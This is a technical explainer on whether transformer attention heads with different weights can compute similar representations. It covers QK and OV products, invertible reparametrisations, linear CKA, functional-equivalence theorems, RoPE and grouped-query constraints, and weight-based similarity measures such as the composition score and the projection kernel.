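# Whether attention heads with different weights can learn similar representations

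## What a head computes and what it means for two heads to be similar

A transformer, the type of neural network behind current large language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Its attention heads carry information from one token to another. GPT2-small, an early OpenAI language model that researchers still use as a test case, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. Four weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, define each head. They start as random numbers, and training adjusts them.

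Two heads with quite different matrices can have similar representations, meaning similar internal patterns or vectors when the same text passes through them. The match can be exact, following from algebra alone, or approximate, holding only for the kind of text on which someone checked it. Similar representations do not by themselves show that two heads have the same function, because two heads can attend to exactly the same words and push the model's prediction in opposite directions. Whether heads are similar matters most in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a trained network's algorithms from its weights and activations, because a finding about one head is much more useful if it also applies to others.

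### One token through a head

The model keeps a vector at each token position, which starts as the token's embedding (the vector that the model stores for that token). Each layer then adds its output to this vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls it the residual stream. Let $x_i$ be the residual stream at position $i$, written as a row of $d$ numbers ($d = 768$ in GPT2-small).

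Take the text "red fox saw red" and follow the last token through one head. Multiplying its vector by $W_Q$ gives a much shorter vector, the query:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q$$

In GPT2-small the query has 64 numbers, and this length is the head dimension $d_h$. Every position $j$ that the head may read from, which in a model of this type means the current position and all earlier ones, gets a key of the same length, $k_j = x_j W_K$. The score between two positions is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the head dimension:

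$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i k_j^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

Suppose the four scores for the last "red" are 0 for the first "red", 3 for "fox", 0 for "saw" and 0 for the last "red" itself. The softmax function turns them into positive weights that sum to one by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. "Fox" gets a weight of 0.87 and the other three get about 0.04 each. These four weights are one row of the attention pattern $A$, a table with a row for each position in the text.

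So far the head has only settled where to read. What it reads comes from the value vectors, $v_j = x_j W_V$. The head averages them with the attention weights, and $W_O$ maps the average back to the full width of the residual stream:

$$o_i = \Big(\sum_j A_{ij} v_j\Big) W_O$$

The vector $o_i$ is the head's output, which the model adds to the residual stream at position $i$. In the example, it is mostly the result of applying $W_V$ and $W_O$ to the representation of "fox". If that raises the probability of "fox" as the next word, the model is using the fact that "fox" followed "red" once as evidence that it may do so again. Elhage and colleagues called a head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token after it an "induction head". They found such heads only in models with at least two attention layers. The usual explanation is that the key at "fox" has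 to contain the information that the previous token was "red", which a head in an earlier layer must first write there.

Implementations usually join the averaged values of all the heads in a layer and multiply them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to running each head separately and adding the results, so it makes sense to speak of a single head's output.

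### The two products

Substituting the definitions of query, key and value into the formulas above shows something that the step-by-step account hides:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i\,(W_Q W_K^\top)\,x_j^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j\,(W_V W_O)$$

The query and key matrices affect a head's output only through $W_Q W_K^\top$, the QK product, and the value and output matrices only through $W_V W_O$, the OV product. (Elhage and colleagues write vectors as columns, so they write these products as $W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_O W_V$.) In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) describe the QK product as determining *where* the head moves information from and the OV product as determining *what* it moves.

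Elhage and colleagues suggest a thought experiment that shows how clean this division is. If we record every attention pattern in one run of the model, then run it again with those patterns frozen, each head's output in the second run is a linear function of the vectors it reads. Once the attention weight from a position to a source token is fixed, the effect of that token depends only on the token and the OV product.

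A head computes where to read separately from what to add, which can make wrong completions more likely. Suppose a single head in a one-layer model helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The current word, "in" or "at", affects only how strongly the head reads from "keep". The head adds the same thing after reading "keep" in both cases, so it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" calls such side effects bugs and reports finding them often.

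Each product is a 768 by 768 matrix in GPT2-small, but its rank is at most 64 because it passes through a 64-dimensional bottleneck. A head therefore cannot read most directions in the residual stream. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) gives the example of a layer that identifies the previous token by reading only a subspace that encodes position. The layer would treat two tokens the same if they differed only outside that subspace.

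Most real models normalise the residual stream before a head reads it, so $x_i$ should stand for the normalised vector. Some also add bias terms, which the formulas here leave out. A bigger complication is rotary positional encoding (RoPE), which many recent models use. RoPE rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. This inserts a rotation between $W_Q$ and $W_K^\top$ that varies with the distance between the two tokens, so the QK product alone no longer determines the scores.

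### Which representation?

A head's "representation" could mean any of the following things it computes for a text of $n$ tokens:

| Object | Size | Weights it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Query vectors | $n \times d_h$ | $W_Q$ |
| Key vectors | $n \times d_h$ | $W_K$ |
| Attention pattern | $n \times n$ | $W_Q$, $W_K$ |
| Value vectors | $n \times d_h$ | $W_V$ |
| Written output | $n \times d$ | all four |

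Agreement on one row of this table guarantees very little about the others. For example, if we copy a head but flip the sign of every entry in $W_O$, the copy has the same queries, keys, attention pattern and value vectors as the original on every text, but its output is the negative of the original's, so it pushes the prediction away from "fox" whenever the original pushes towards it.

Some models use grouped-query attention, which saves memory by having several query heads share one key head and one value head. The heads in a group therefore have identical keys and values, but they can attend to completely different tokens because their queries differ.

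Two heads can also write similar vectors when their attention patterns differ. Suppose "fox" occurs twice in a text, and one head attends to the first occurrence while another attends to the second. Their attention patterns barely overlap. But if the heads have the same OV product, and the residual stream at the two positions is similar in the directions the heads read, they write nearly the same vector.

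All of these objects depend on the input as well as on the weights. Heads in the same layer receive the same vectors, but heads in different layers receive different ones even on the same text, because the layers in between have added to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating a model's whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change what the model does. So there is no reason to expect coordinate 12 in one model to correspond to coordinate 12 in another that was trained separately. Two heads could serve the same function in two models and still produce vectors that look unrelated when compared coordinate by coordinate.

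### Different weights, same function

"Different weights" has two meanings. In the weaker sense, the raw matrices differ but the QK and OV products are the same. For example, doubling every entry of $W_V$ and halving every entry of $W_O$ leaves the head's output unchanged. This is the simplest case of a reparametrisation, a change to the weights that preserves the computed function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues a family of such changes for attention. In the stronger sense, the products differ too, and the heads are in general different functions. If they still produce similar representations, the similarity must come from the texts or from how training has shaped the two heads.

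"Same function" needs even more care, since people use it for at least four relations between heads.

The strictest form of similarity is exact equivalence, which means the two heads give the same output for every possible input, including sequences of vectors that no real text would produce. We can prove this using algebra on the weights, but not by testing any number of examples.

In a weaker sense, two heads are similar if they agree on a given set of texts. Their OV products may differ only in directions that the residual stream hardly ever uses, so the difference does not show up on ordinary text but might on unusual text. Zhao and colleagues make the same distinction for whole networks, between weight changes that preserve the output on all data and changes that are guaranteed to preserve it only on a particular batch. They also describe a still weaker condition, where only the average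 output over a distribution of data stays the same. Two heads that "behave the same on average" may therefore be much less similar than the phrase suggests, because two linear maps that agree on the mean input have the same average output but can disagree on nearly every individual input.

Attention layers can also be trained explicitly to agree on data. An update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes an attempt to train a new attention layer, with many more heads, to reproduce an existing layer's outputs given the same inputs. This objective does not require any head in the new layer to have the same weights as a head in the old one.

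Two heads are interchangeable within a given model if one head, or part of it, can replace the other with little change in the model's behaviour. Exactly equivalent heads are always interchangeable, but many inequivalent heads may be too. If a head contributes almost nothing on the texts in question, almost any other harmless head could replace it. Other heads may also make up for what the replacement lacks. Elhage and colleagues mention a related difficulty with interpreting weights: a head might give a token a weight of zero because another head already attends to that token and does what is needed.

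A shared role label is the loosest of the four. The label "induction head" describes where a head attends under certain conditions, but not what it writes or what it does on the rest of the text. The labels also depend on a cut-off. For GPT2-small, Yamagiwa and colleagues started from an existing set of annotations, scored heads for induction behaviour and for attending to the previous token, and extended each label to heads in the top ten on its score. They also rechecked three heads that earlier work had labelled as duplicate-token heads (heads that attend to an earlier copy of the current token) and replaced one with a head that scored higher. The labels can still be useful, but two heads with the same label may share only a high rank on one test.

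Someone comparing two heads could therefore claim that their weights match, that their representations match, that their functions match, or that they can replace each other. These four claims are separate, and evidence for one can bear on the others only with an argument that connects them.

### Linear CKA

Researchers can compare the attention patterns of two heads cell by cell, because each cell refers to a pair of positions in the text. They can also compare the written outputs of two heads in the same model coordinate by coordinate, because both heads write to the same residual stream. Value vectors are harder to compare, because the 64 coordinates inside one head have no natural counterparts inside another. Written outputs have the same problem when the heads come from separately trained models.

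A common way around this problem is centered kernel alignment (CKA). In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) took this index from earlier work on kernel methods and proposed it for comparing neural networks. Its linear version starts from two matrices of activations, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per input and the same inputs in the same order. The matrices can have different widths. For language models, an input usually means a token position. In *Unraveling Syntax*, for example, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026) ran a set of sequences through each of their small transformers, recorded the output of every attention layer at every position, and stacked the results into one matrix per layer. To compare single heads, one would instead stack the value vectors or written outputs of one head.

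The next step is to centre both matrices, by subtracting from each column its mean. Linear CKA is then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of all squared entries.

Linear CKA compares two tables of dot products. $XX^\top$ contains the dot products between every pair of inputs as the first head represents them, and $YY^\top$ contains the same for the second head. Multiplying the two tables entry by entry and summing the results gives $\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2$, the numerator of the formula. The denominator is the product of the tables' Frobenius norms. Linear CKA is therefore the cosine of the angle between the two tables, as the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) also describes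 it, and it ranges from 0 to 1. It measures whether tokens that are close together in the first head's vectors are also close together in the second's, and likewise for tokens that are far apart, without matching individual coordinates between the heads.

Rotating or reflecting all of a head's vectors together does not change its CKA with another head, and neither does multiplying them all by a common factor. Reordering the coordinates or flipping every sign counts as a rotation or reflection. Adding the same vector to every row also leaves the CKA unchanged, because the rows are centred. For example, suppose four tokens have the vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) in one head, and a second head has the same four points turned by ninety degrees and doubled in size. The CKA between the two heads is exactly 1.

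Unequal stretching does lower the score. It drops to 0.78 if the second head's points are the original four with only the first coordinate multiplied by 3. Kornblith and colleagues chose this behaviour deliberately, for two reasons. First, they proved that an index which ignores every invertible linear transformation cannot distinguish between representations whose rank equals the number of inputs. A 64-dimensional head can only reach that rank with 64 inputs or fewer, so this is hardly a concern with thousands of tokens. The second reason applies better to heads. Training by gradient descent is sensitive to unequal stretching, and in their image classifiers the directions of largest variation were similar across training runs, which suggests that the relative scale of directions is worth measuring.

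$W_O$ can undo any invertible stretch of the value vectors, so two heads with the same attention pattern could compute the same function yet have a CKA score of 0.78 on their value vectors and 1 on their written outputs. A CKA score between two heads therefore means little unless we know which vectors it compares.

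## When different weight matrices give exactly the same head

Since $W_V$ and $W_O$ affect a head's output only through their product, we can do much more to them than double one and halve the other. Take any invertible $d_h \times d_h$ matrix $M$, and replace $W_V$ with $W_V M$ and $W_O$ with $M^{-1} W_O$. The new head's OV product is

$$(W_V M)(M^{-1} W_O) = W_V W_O,$$

so it writes the same output as the old head on every input. Inside the head, each value vector $v_j$ has become $v_j M$. In effect, $M$ chooses new coordinates for the head's internal space, and the new output matrix converts back from them.

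Queries and keys have the same freedom, except that the key side needs a transpose:

$$(W_Q M)(W_K M^{-\top})^\top = W_Q M M^{-1} W_K^\top = W_Q W_K^\top$$

Here $M^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse of $M$. The queries and keys can use a different matrix from the values and outputs, so each head has two independent choices of coordinates.

*Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the special case where $M$ is a rotation, and uses it to bring the weights of different models closer together before merging them. A rotation is its own inverse transpose, so the queries and keys rotate together. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) also allows only rotations for queries and keys because it applies the same matrix to both, which is more restrictive than necessary.

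The order of the heads is arbitrary too. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) expresses an attention layer as a sum over its heads, and reordering the terms of a sum does not change it. The 12 heads in a layer of GPT2-small could be stored in 479,001,600 orders. A head's number therefore does not indicate which head it corresponds to in another model.

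If the model adds biases to its queries and keys, those biases have to change along with the matrices, as Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, works out. The key bias turns out to have no effect at all in a model without rotary encoding. It adds the same amount, the dot product of the query with the bias, to every score in a row, and softmax ignores a constant added to every score. Two heads could have wildly different key biases and still have identical attention patterns. (Under RoPE this argument fails, because the rotation makes the added amount depend on position.)

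Morrow also calculates that each of the two products in a head leaves $d_h^2$ numbers undetermined. In GPT2-small, that is 4,096 per product, or 8,192 for a head with 196,608 weights. This is only one in 24, but it is enough to make two copies of the same head look unrelated. If $M$ is a random rotation in 64 dimensions, the cosine similarity between $W_V$ and $W_V M$ will usually be close to zero.

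Theory also suggests that training leaves equivalent heads in different coordinates. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) shows that if training took infinitely small steps, the matrix $W_Q^\top W_Q - W_K^\top W_K$ would keep its initial value for every head in a standard attention layer. Two heads that started from different random weights and reached the same QK product would then generally still have different query and key matrices. Real training takes finite steps, and Nguyen and Montúfar saw some of these quantities drift over a long run on a language model, so the influence of the starting weights may fade.

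### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a head has $d = d_h = 2$, with $W_V$ and $W_O$ both equal to the identity matrix. Three tokens have the residual-stream vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), which are also their value vectors. These vectors sum to zero, so they are already centred for CKA.

First let $M$ be a rotation by 90 degrees. The old and new $W_V$, treated as lists of four numbers, have a cosine similarity of 0. The rotation turns all the value vectors together, so their CKA with the old ones is exactly 1.

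Now let $M$ be the diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 1. The value vectors become (10, 0), (0, 1) and (−10, −1). With $X$ for the old value vectors and $Y$ for the new ones, the matrices in the CKA formula are

$$X^\top X = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad Y^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix} 200 & 10 \\ 10 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad Y^\top X = \begin{pmatrix} 20 & 10 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

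The numerator is $400 + 100 + 1 + 4 = 505$. The denominator is $\sqrt{10} \times \sqrt{40204} \approx 634$, so the CKA is about 0.80. The head's output is still exactly the same, because $W_O$ now divides the first coordinate by 10. For the third token, this turns (−10, −1) back into (−1, −1).

The drop in CKA depends on which direction $M$ stretches. These three tokens vary most along the diagonal (1, 1) and least along (1, −1). If $M$ stretches by a factor of 10 along (1, −1) and does not stretch along (1, 1), the CKA falls to 0.34.

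| $M$ | Cosine of old and new $W_V$ | CKA of value vectors | Change in written output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 90 degrees | 0 | 1 | None |
| Stretch by 10 along (1, 0) | 0.77 | 0.80 | None |
| Stretch by 10 along (1, −1) | 0.77 | 0.34 | None |

In this example, weight similarity is lowest in the row where CKA indicates a perfect match. Both numbers change between rows even though the head's function stays the same.

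This matters in practice because people often compute scores from the raw matrices and treat them as properties of the head. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) examines gradient sizes, which some methods use to decide which heads to remove. Multiplying a head's $W_Q$ by $c$ and dividing its $W_K$ by $c$ changes no prediction, but it divides the query gradient by $c$ and multiplies the key gradient by $c$. Kim proved that rescaling heads by suitable factors can produce any importance ranking. In the most extreme of 14 pruning tests, Kim removed 22 heads from each of two versions of a sentiment classifier that made identical predictions before pruning. The two rankings disagreed on only four of the 22 heads, but one pruned model was right 94.84% of the time and the other 50.92%, which is about chance.

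Kim chose those rescalings deliberately. The eight public models in the study were much closer to balance, and balancing their paired matrices would take scaling factors between 0.84 and 1.08. But the rankings changed even under the mildest rescalings Kim tried.

The cosine between two key vectors has the same defect. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) discusses a method that uses this cosine to choose which keys to delete from a model's memory and points out that it can delete different keys in two versions of the same model.

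### The converse

Heads with equal products are the same function. Could two heads with different products also agree on every input? In a standard attention layer, the answer is almost always no. Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, proved this, and Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, give the theorem in a form that compares two layers with possibly different numbers of heads. It makes two assumptions:

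- All the matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ have full rank, meaning rank $d_h$.
- Within each layer, no two heads have the same QK product.

If two such layers give the same output for every input sequence, they must have the same number of heads. We can then turn one layer into the other using only a reordering of its heads and two invertible matrices per head, one for queries and keys and another for values and outputs.

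The proof uses the independence of heads. If several heads have QK products that all differ, and their outputs add up to zero on every input, then all of their OV products must be zero. This is because multiplying out the softmax denominators leaves a sum of exponentials, and exponentials with different exponents cannot cancel for all inputs.

We pool the heads of both layers and flip the sign of every output in the second. Since the layers agree, the pooled outputs sum to zero. If we then group the heads by QK product, the signed OV products in each group must also sum to zero. By the first assumption no OV product is zero, and by the second each group contains at most one head from each layer. Every head is therefore grouped with exactly one head from the other layer, and the two have equal OV products. Finally, by a standard fact of linear algebra, any two ways of factoring the same rank-64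 matrix through 64 dimensions differ by an invertible $M$.

The theorem describes attention in which every position can attend to every other, but it also applies to attention layers like those in GPT2-small, where each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The last token in a sequence can attend to everything, so its output is the same with or without this restriction. Any token can be placed last, and without rotary encoding the order of the others makes no difference. So if two layers with the restriction agree on all inputs, they also agree without it, and the theorem applies. The theorem also holds when position encodings are added to the input. Tran, Bui and colleagues note that these encodings only shift the input, and the theorem already covers all inputs.

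Randomly chosen weights satisfy the theorem's assumptions with probability one, and both papers rely on this. But the theorem covers only layers that compute exactly the same function, so it gives no guarantee about two layers that agree to within one percent. A trained head might have full rank while some of its 64 directions contribute almost nothing, and then very different weights in those directions would give almost the same function.

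A real model also cannot produce every input. LayerNorm, the normalisation step in GPT2-small, subtracts the mean of each vector's coordinates before it reaches a head. Once we merge LayerNorm's learned scale and shift into the head's own weights and biases, the coordinates of each $x_i$ always sum to zero. We could then add the same vector to every row of $W_Q$, which would change the QK product without changing any query. So even within one layer, unequal products do not quite prove that two heads behave differently in the model.

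### Two heads with the same QK product

The second assumption excludes a case that is worth looking at. Suppose two heads in a layer have the same QK product. They have the same attention pattern $A$ on every text, so their combined output is

$$A X W_V^{(1)} W_O^{(1)} + A X W_V^{(2)} W_O^{(2)} = A X \left( W_V^{(1)} W_O^{(1)} + W_V^{(2)} W_O^{(2)} \right),$$

where $X$ contains the residual-stream vectors, one per row. Only the sum of the two OV products matters to the rest of the model.

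Let $C$ be an OV product that raises the probability of the attended word. In one version of the layer, the first head has the OV product $3C$ and the second has $-2C$. In another version, both have $\tfrac{1}{2}C$. The two versions compute the same function, but in the first, one head promotes the word and the other suppresses it, while in the second the heads are identical. Experiments on single heads would not settle which description is right, because their results also depend on the version. For example, ablating the first head, which means removing its output to see what the model loses, makes the layer lower the word's probability in the first version but only halves the layer's effect in the second. Even the number of heads is arbitrary, since a single head with the OV product $C$ could replace both.

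Only some splits of the sum are possible, because each OV product has rank at most $d_h$. But we can treat the pair as one head of double width and apply any invertible $2d_h \times 2d_h$ matrix to its values and outputs. With $d_h = 64$, this matrix has 16,384 free entries, compared with 8,192 when we transform each head separately.

Separately initialised heads will not have exactly equal QK products, but the argument doesn't require this. If two heads have the same attention patterns on a particular set of texts, they affect the model's behaviour on those texts only through the sum of their OV products. The weights still determine how much each head contributes to that sum, but dividing it differently between the heads would not change the layer's output on those texts.

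### Rotary encoding

With RoPE's rotation written out, the score between two positions is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i W_Q R_{i-j} W_K^\top x_j^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

RoPE divides the coordinates of a head into pairs, so a head of size 128 has 64 two-dimensional planes. $R_{i-j}$ rotates each plane by an angle proportional to the distance between the two tokens. The first plane rotates by one radian per token, and each later plane rotates more slowly than the one before.

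Changing coordinates with $M$ now gives $M R_{i-j} M^{-1}$ in the middle, and the scores stay the same only if this equals $R_{i-j}$ at every distance. So applying $M$ and then rotating must give the same result as rotating and then applying $M$. This means $M$ can't mix coordinates from different planes, because those planes turn at different speeds, and it can't stretch the two coordinates within a plane by different amounts. The diagonal matrix from the earlier example, with entries 10 and 1, does stretch them by different amounts. If it is used as $M$, the query (1, 0) and the key (0, 1) still have a score of 0 when there is no rotation between them, but with a quarter turn between them, the size of the score changes from 1 to 10.

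With RoPE, the only query-key changes that leave the head the same are a rotation and a uniform scaling of each plane. These changes have two free numbers per plane, so a head of size 128 has 128 free numbers for its queries and keys instead of 16,384. *Power law graph attention* (2026) notes that the underlying problem, finding all matrices that commute with a given matrix whose eigenvalues are distinct, is classical. Tran, Bui and colleagues proved the matching converse for attention with RoPE, that under similar assumptions the only symmetries are these plane-by-plane changes, the value-output changes and the reordering of heads.

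RoPE doesn't change the value vectors, so the 16,384 free numbers for values and outputs remain. *GaugeQuant* (2026) describes a method that searches for coordinates in which a model's numbers are easier to compress. It rotates the value vectors freely but leaves queries and keys alone, because one angle per plane is too little freedom to help. The same difference affects comparisons between heads in a RoPE model, because value coordinates are as arbitrary as they would be without RoPE, while query and key coordinates are arbitrary only within each plane.

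Under RoPE, equal QK products guarantee equal scores only when a token attends to itself. According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, the comparison should cover the product $W_Q R_n W_K^\top$ (in that paper's notation) at every distance $n$.

### Shared keys and normalised queries

In grouped-query attention, heads in the same group cannot change coordinates independently. If we apply $M^{-\top}$ to the shared keys, every query head in the group has to use the same $M$. If we change the coordinates of the shared values, we have to make the same correction to the output matrix of every head in the group. Nguyen and Montúfar proved that, without RoPE, these coordinate changes are the only freedom near a typical setting of the weights. Like the theorem for standard attention, their result requires full-rank matrices and distinct QK products. Because the result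 is local, it does not cover reorderings. We can reorder the query heads within a group or move whole groups, but in general we cannot move one query head to another group.

In a layer with 32 query heads of size 128 in 8 groups, the query-key freedom without RoPE is $8 \times 16{,}384 = 131{,}072$ numbers, a quarter of what 32 separate heads would have. With RoPE, it shrinks to $8 \times 128 = 1{,}024$, consistent with Morrow's count for models that combine grouped query heads and RoPE. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) points out that simple rescaling, with one factor per group, still leaves the heads in such models exactly unchanged.

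Sharing keys makes query heads easier to compare, because all the heads in a group use the same internal coordinates. If two of them give a token the same query vector, their vectors will still match after any allowed change of coordinates. This isn't guaranteed for heads that don't share keys.

Some models also normalise each query and key before taking their dot product. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) describes a version that divides each vector by its root-mean-square size, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. The heads of a layer usually share these weights. If we hold the weights fixed and ignore a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, we can work out from this formula which changes of coordinates still leave the head unchanged.

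- Rescaling becomes easier. Multiplying $W_Q$ by any positive number has no effect at all, because the normalisation removes it, so $W_K$ does not need to shrink in return.
- Unequal stretching stops working, because it changes the sizes of different vectors by different factors. Apart from scale, $M$ must be a rotation or reflection.
- Most rotations fail as well. For each coordinate, multiply the learned query weight by the learned key weight. If these 128 results all differ in size, the only changes left besides rescaling are sign flips, applied to the same coordinate of the queries and the keys. If they are all equal, every rotation still works.

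In a model that also uses RoPE, a change must satisfy both constraints, which leaves at most one angle per plane besides the two scale factors. Neither constraint affects the values and outputs. A modern model may therefore have almost no freedom left in its queries and keys, while its value vectors can still be rotated and stretched freely.

### Different layers and different models

All of this assumes that the heads read the same vectors. A head in layer 3 and a head in layer 7 with equal QK and OV products compute the same function, but on different inputs, so a head that attends to the previous token in layer 3 could do something else in layer 7. If the model represents the same information in different directions at the two layers, two heads would need different products to respond to text in the same way.

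Between separately trained models, the arbitrary coordinates of the residual stream affect the products too. Suppose we rotate the whole stream of one model by a $d \times d$ matrix $U$, so that $x_i$ becomes $x_i U$. To keep the model working, we replace $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ with $U^\top W_Q$, $U^\top W_K$ and $U^\top W_V$, and $W_O$ with $W_O U$. The OV product is then

$$U^\top W_V W_O\, U,$$

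and the QK product changes in the same way. If a head's OV product in two dimensions copies the first coordinate and discards the second, a rotation by 90 degrees gives a head that copies the second and discards the first. The two OV products have a cosine similarity of 0, even though each head does the same thing in its own model.

François and Ravera stress that this rotation of the residual stream differs from a change of coordinates inside a head. The internal change affects only one head and leaves its products unchanged. The rotation changes the products of every head at once, and everything else that reads from or writes to the stream must change to match. We can't expect the model to keep working if we apply the rotation to only one head.

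Whether the symmetry holds also depends on how the model normalises the stream. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size. A rotation does not change that size, so the symmetry is exact once we merge any learned scales into the matrices that follow. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, and a rotation generally changes that mean. Tran, Bui and colleagues therefore note that models with LayerNorm have to be rewritten before the symmetry holds.

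They also say they know of no complete account of a deep model's symmetries across its layers. If we know a layer's output for every input, the theorem determines that layer's heads, up to the changes above. Knowing only the whole model's output for every text is much weaker evidence, and two models could give the same outputs while dividing the computation differently among their layers. Even if they divide it the same way, comparing their QK and OV products makes sense only after estimating the rotation between their residual streams.

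## What can be read and compared from the weights alone

All the heads in a single model read from and write to the same residual stream, so we can compare some properties of their weights directly. Other properties depend on the arbitrary coordinates inside each head, and any meaning we find in them could disappear if we rewrote the head with different but equivalent matrices.

### What survives a change of coordinates

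Each column of $W_Q$ computes one of the 64 numbers in a query. Replacing $W_Q$ with $W_Q M$ turns every column into a mixture of the old ones, so what column 12 detects depends on which version of the head we look at. The same is true of the columns of $W_K$ and $W_V$ and the rows of $W_O$. RoPE removes most of this freedom for queries and keys, but none of it for values and outputs. Each row of $W_Q$ multiplies one coordinate of the residual stream, so it does correspond to something outside the head, but $M$ can change the lengths of the rows and the angles between them. The norm of a single matrix is also arbitrary, since we can double $W_Q$ and halve $W_K$.

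Measurements on real data have the same problem if they refer to individual matrices, as the gradient rankings that Kim tested do. In 66 comparisons of a layer's ranking before and after rescaling, all on text classifiers, the two top-three lists typically shared only one head. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one gave the same top three in all 66 cases, and so did gradients computed after balancing the sizes of the paired matrices. A stable ranking can still be a bad one. Kim notes that after balancing, pruning removes the same heads from both versions of a model, but removing them can still harm accuracy.

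$M$ changes the columns of $W_Q$ but not their span. This span is a 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, containing the directions from which the head can read when it forms a query. The columns of $W_K$ and $W_V$ define read subspaces in the same way, and the rows of $W_O$ span the subspace that the head writes to.

The QK and OV products also stay fixed, and they contain more information than the subspaces. A singular value decomposition splits a product into a sum of simple pieces:

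$$W_Q W_K^\top = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

The $u_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the $v_k$. Piece $k$ contributes to the score when the attending token has a component along $u_k$ and the attended token has one along $v_k$, and the singular value $\sigma_k$ sets the strength. If the strengths all differ, the vectors are unique except that we can flip the signs of $u_k$ and $v_k$ together. In the OV product, $u_k$ is a direction the head reads and $v_k$ is the direction it writes in response.

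The earlier qualifications about RoPE and LayerNorm apply to comparisons of these products too.

### Connection and overlap

Elhage and colleagues used the products to estimate which heads feed which others. Suppose an earlier head $h$ reads a token $x$. It writes $x\,\mathrm{OV}_h$, where $\mathrm{OV}_h$ is its OV product. If a later head $h'$ forms a query from this, its scores depend on $x\,\mathrm{OV}_h\,\mathrm{QK}_{h'}$. The composition score compares the size of the combined matrix with the sizes of its parts:

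$$\mathrm{CS}(h, h') = \frac{\lVert \mathrm{OV}_h\, \mathrm{QK}_{h'} \rVert_F}{\lVert \mathrm{OV}_h \rVert_F \, \lVert \mathrm{QK}_{h'} \rVert_F}$$

Transposing $\mathrm{QK}_{h'}$ gives the score for keys, and replacing it with $\mathrm{OV}_{h'}$ gives the score for values.

Two heads can have a high composition score without being alike. In a two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found high key-composition scores between induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token, although the two kinds of head do different jobs, one after the other. To look for similar heads, we have to compare matrices of the same type, such as two query matrices.

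Yamagiwa and colleagues object that the composition score can depend mostly on a few strong directions. Suppose head A writes along two perpendicular directions, with strength 10 along the first and strength 1 along the second. Head B reads A's first direction and another direction that A never writes along, both with strength 1. Head C reads A's second direction and another direction that A never writes along, also both with strength 1. B and C each read one of A's directions, but the composition score with A is 0.70 for B and 0.07 for C.

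Their alternative, the projection kernel, ignores strength and compares only the subspaces. It uses principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and so on up to 64. If the columns of $U$ and $U'$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the projection kernel is

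$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i = \lVert U^\top U' \rVert_F^2$$

The projection kernel ranges from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 64 for identical ones. In the example, A has a projection kernel of 1 with both B and C, because it shares one direction with each. This correctly counts the directions the heads share, but B probably receives much more from A than C does.

The projection kernel needs a baseline because two random subspaces also overlap. Yamagiwa and colleagues derive an approximation in which random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional stream have an average projection kernel of 5.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. A value of 6 would therefore be far above chance, though the overlap would still be small. They advise caution with significance tests because even the weight pairings that looked most random had a slightly different spread from the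 one the approximation predicts.

Two heads whose subspaces overlap perfectly can still compute different functions. If we insert an invertible $64 \times 64$ matrix $N$ between $W_V$ and $W_O$ without cancelling it, the head still reads from and writes to the same subspaces, but its OV product becomes $W_V N W_O$, which can map what it reads to what it writes in a completely different way. For example, $N = -I$ gives the sign-flipped copy, which pushes every prediction in the opposite direction but has a projection kernel of 64, the maximum, with the original on all four matrices.

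### CKA on weight matrices

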